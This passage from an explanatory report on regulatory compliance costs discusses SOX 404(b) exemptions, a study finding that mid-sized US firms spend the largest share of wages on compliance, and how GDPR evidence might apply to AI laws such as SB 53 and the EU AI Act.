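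The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did less for companies just above the original line. It told the SEC to study whether it could reduce the burden for those with a market value of $75 million to $250 million. The SEC also had to consider whether an exemption would encourage more of them to list in the United States, according to Posner (2011), in *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*, a note from the law firm Cooley. The study appeared in April 2011. FindKnowDo's *Study and Recommendations on Section 404(b) of SOX for Small Public Issuers* (2011) describes the study's two main goals as keeping existing investor protections and making audits more effective and efficient.

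### Why mid-sized companies spend the largest share

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) looked at American regulation as a whole and found that the smallest companies did not spend the largest share of their money on compliance. They would be expected to if most compliance work were a fixed cost. The Review of Financial Studies published the paper in April 2026.

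"The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States" estimates the share of a company's wages that goes to complying with rules. It identifies which of the 19,636 job tasks on a government list involve compliance, then combines this with a survey of the jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. Suppose a company employs only a personnel manager who earns $100,000 and an engineer who earns $150,000. If 10% of the manager's work and 1% of the engineer's is regulatory, the company spends $11,500 on compliance, or 4.6% of its wages.

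The average company spent 1.34% of its wages on compliance under the narrowest definition, and 3.33% under a broader one that includes tax work. Under the narrow definition, the share rose steadily from about 1.1% in companies with one or two employees to 1.67% in those with around 500, then fell in larger companies. The share in mid-sized companies was about 47% higher than in the smallest ones and 18% higher than in the largest.

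The most likely reason for the rise is that many rules don't apply to small companies. Trebbi and colleagues divided compliance tasks into those that respond more to new requirements and those that respond more to enforcement. Requirements accounted for 0.55 of the 0.57 percentage point difference between the smallest companies and those with about 500 employees. The researchers found no sign that lighter enforcement explained the difference. But they measured enforcement by the number of regulatory staff at federal agencies, which doesn't show how often an inspector visits a company with ten employees.

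Fixed costs probably explain the fall among larger companies. As companies grow, specialists do more of their compliance work, and spending on these specialists almost triples between companies with 50 employees and those with 5,000. A specialist can write one procedure for the whole company, which is cheaper than having each department work out its own.

Under American regulation in general, the smallest companies don't always pay the most. This finding is consistent with the theory of fixed costs, which applies to companies with the same duties, because exemptions leave very small American companies with fewer duties. If legislators removed those exemptions, the smallest companies' costs might well be different.

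The measure also leaves out the initial work of learning the rules and setting up a system, and the cost of outside help such as lawyers. Both matter a great deal to startups. In surveys cited in the study, outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but these figures cover whole industries rather than very small companies alone.

Even a little outside advice could change the result for a two-person company. The gap of 0.57 percentage points would close if the company spent that much more on outside help, as a share of wages, than the mid-sized one did. On $200,000 in wages, that is $1,140 a year, or about an hour and a half with a lawyer who charges $750 an hour. The founder's own compliance work may be missing too, because it adds nothing to the wage bill if she takes no salary.

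Trebbi and colleagues checked whether people in the same job do more compliance work at small companies. They examined 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized companies asked for the most regulatory skills, with a peak at about 800 employees. This supports their result, though a startup's advertisement for an engineer may not mention that the job includes writing safety documents.

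For a growing company, the rise in compliance costs between 50 and 500 employees may matter more than the low costs at the start. Exemptions end one after another as the company grows, often before it can afford a specialist for each new area of regulation.

### Measuring the AI laws themselves

Some supporters of regulation think AI laws could attract investment. Abiri (2025) argues in a law article, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Testing this would require a comparison group. California regulates AI and attracts a great deal of AI investment, but the investment came first. Abiri also cites a review of research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness, so the GDPR's effects may not be typical.

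Johnson writes that the GDPR is hard to study because suitable control groups are hard to find, companies comply to different degrees, and enforcement varies. Researchers will face the same problems with the AI laws. For example, American startups that sell in Europe are a poor comparison for European ones because the EU AI Act covers both.

The Act's high-risk rules offer a better comparison. A researcher could compare startups with high-risk and low-risk products, in Europe and elsewhere, before and after December 2027. Both groups face the same economy and privacy law, but the Act requires only the high-risk group to have a quality management system. The researcher would have to classify each startup by the product it had before the rules applied, because some will change their plans to stay out of the high-risk group.

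Jia and colleagues found that the GDPR had considerably smaller effects on investment between its passage in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards. If investors react to the AI Act the same way, a study that ended today would miss most of the effect of the high-risk rules. The app developers seem to have reacted earlier than investors, so the number of new AI products might change before the number of deals does.

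### How far each parallel carries over

The table shows how the older evidence applies to a law like SB 53, which exempts most startups. The GDPR results are more relevant to Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules, which have no such exemption.

| Evidence | What AI safety laws share | What is different | Value for a law that exempts most startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and venture deals | Unclear duties; investors have to check compliance | Limits on the use of personal data | Low, because investors have little to check at an exempt startup |
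| GDPR and apps | Compliance work before launch | Lost advertising income; many cheap products with few users | Very low |
| GDPR and profits | One-off spending on new procedures | The sample has few young or small companies | Some, for the companies covered: the first year may cost the most |
| Section 404 and market value | Outside audit of procedures; a cut-off by size | Licensed auditors; shareholders receive most of the benefit | High if a law requires audits, but only for companies near the cut-off |
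| Companies staying below $75 million | A sudden increase in duties at a threshold | Many companies were near that line; few are near $500 million in revenue | Low for SB 53; higher for a law with a much lower threshold |
| Compliance work in US companies | Lighter duties for small companies | Covers all regulation; leaves out outside lawyers and set-up costs | Fairly high: exemptions can outweigh the disadvantage of fixed costs |
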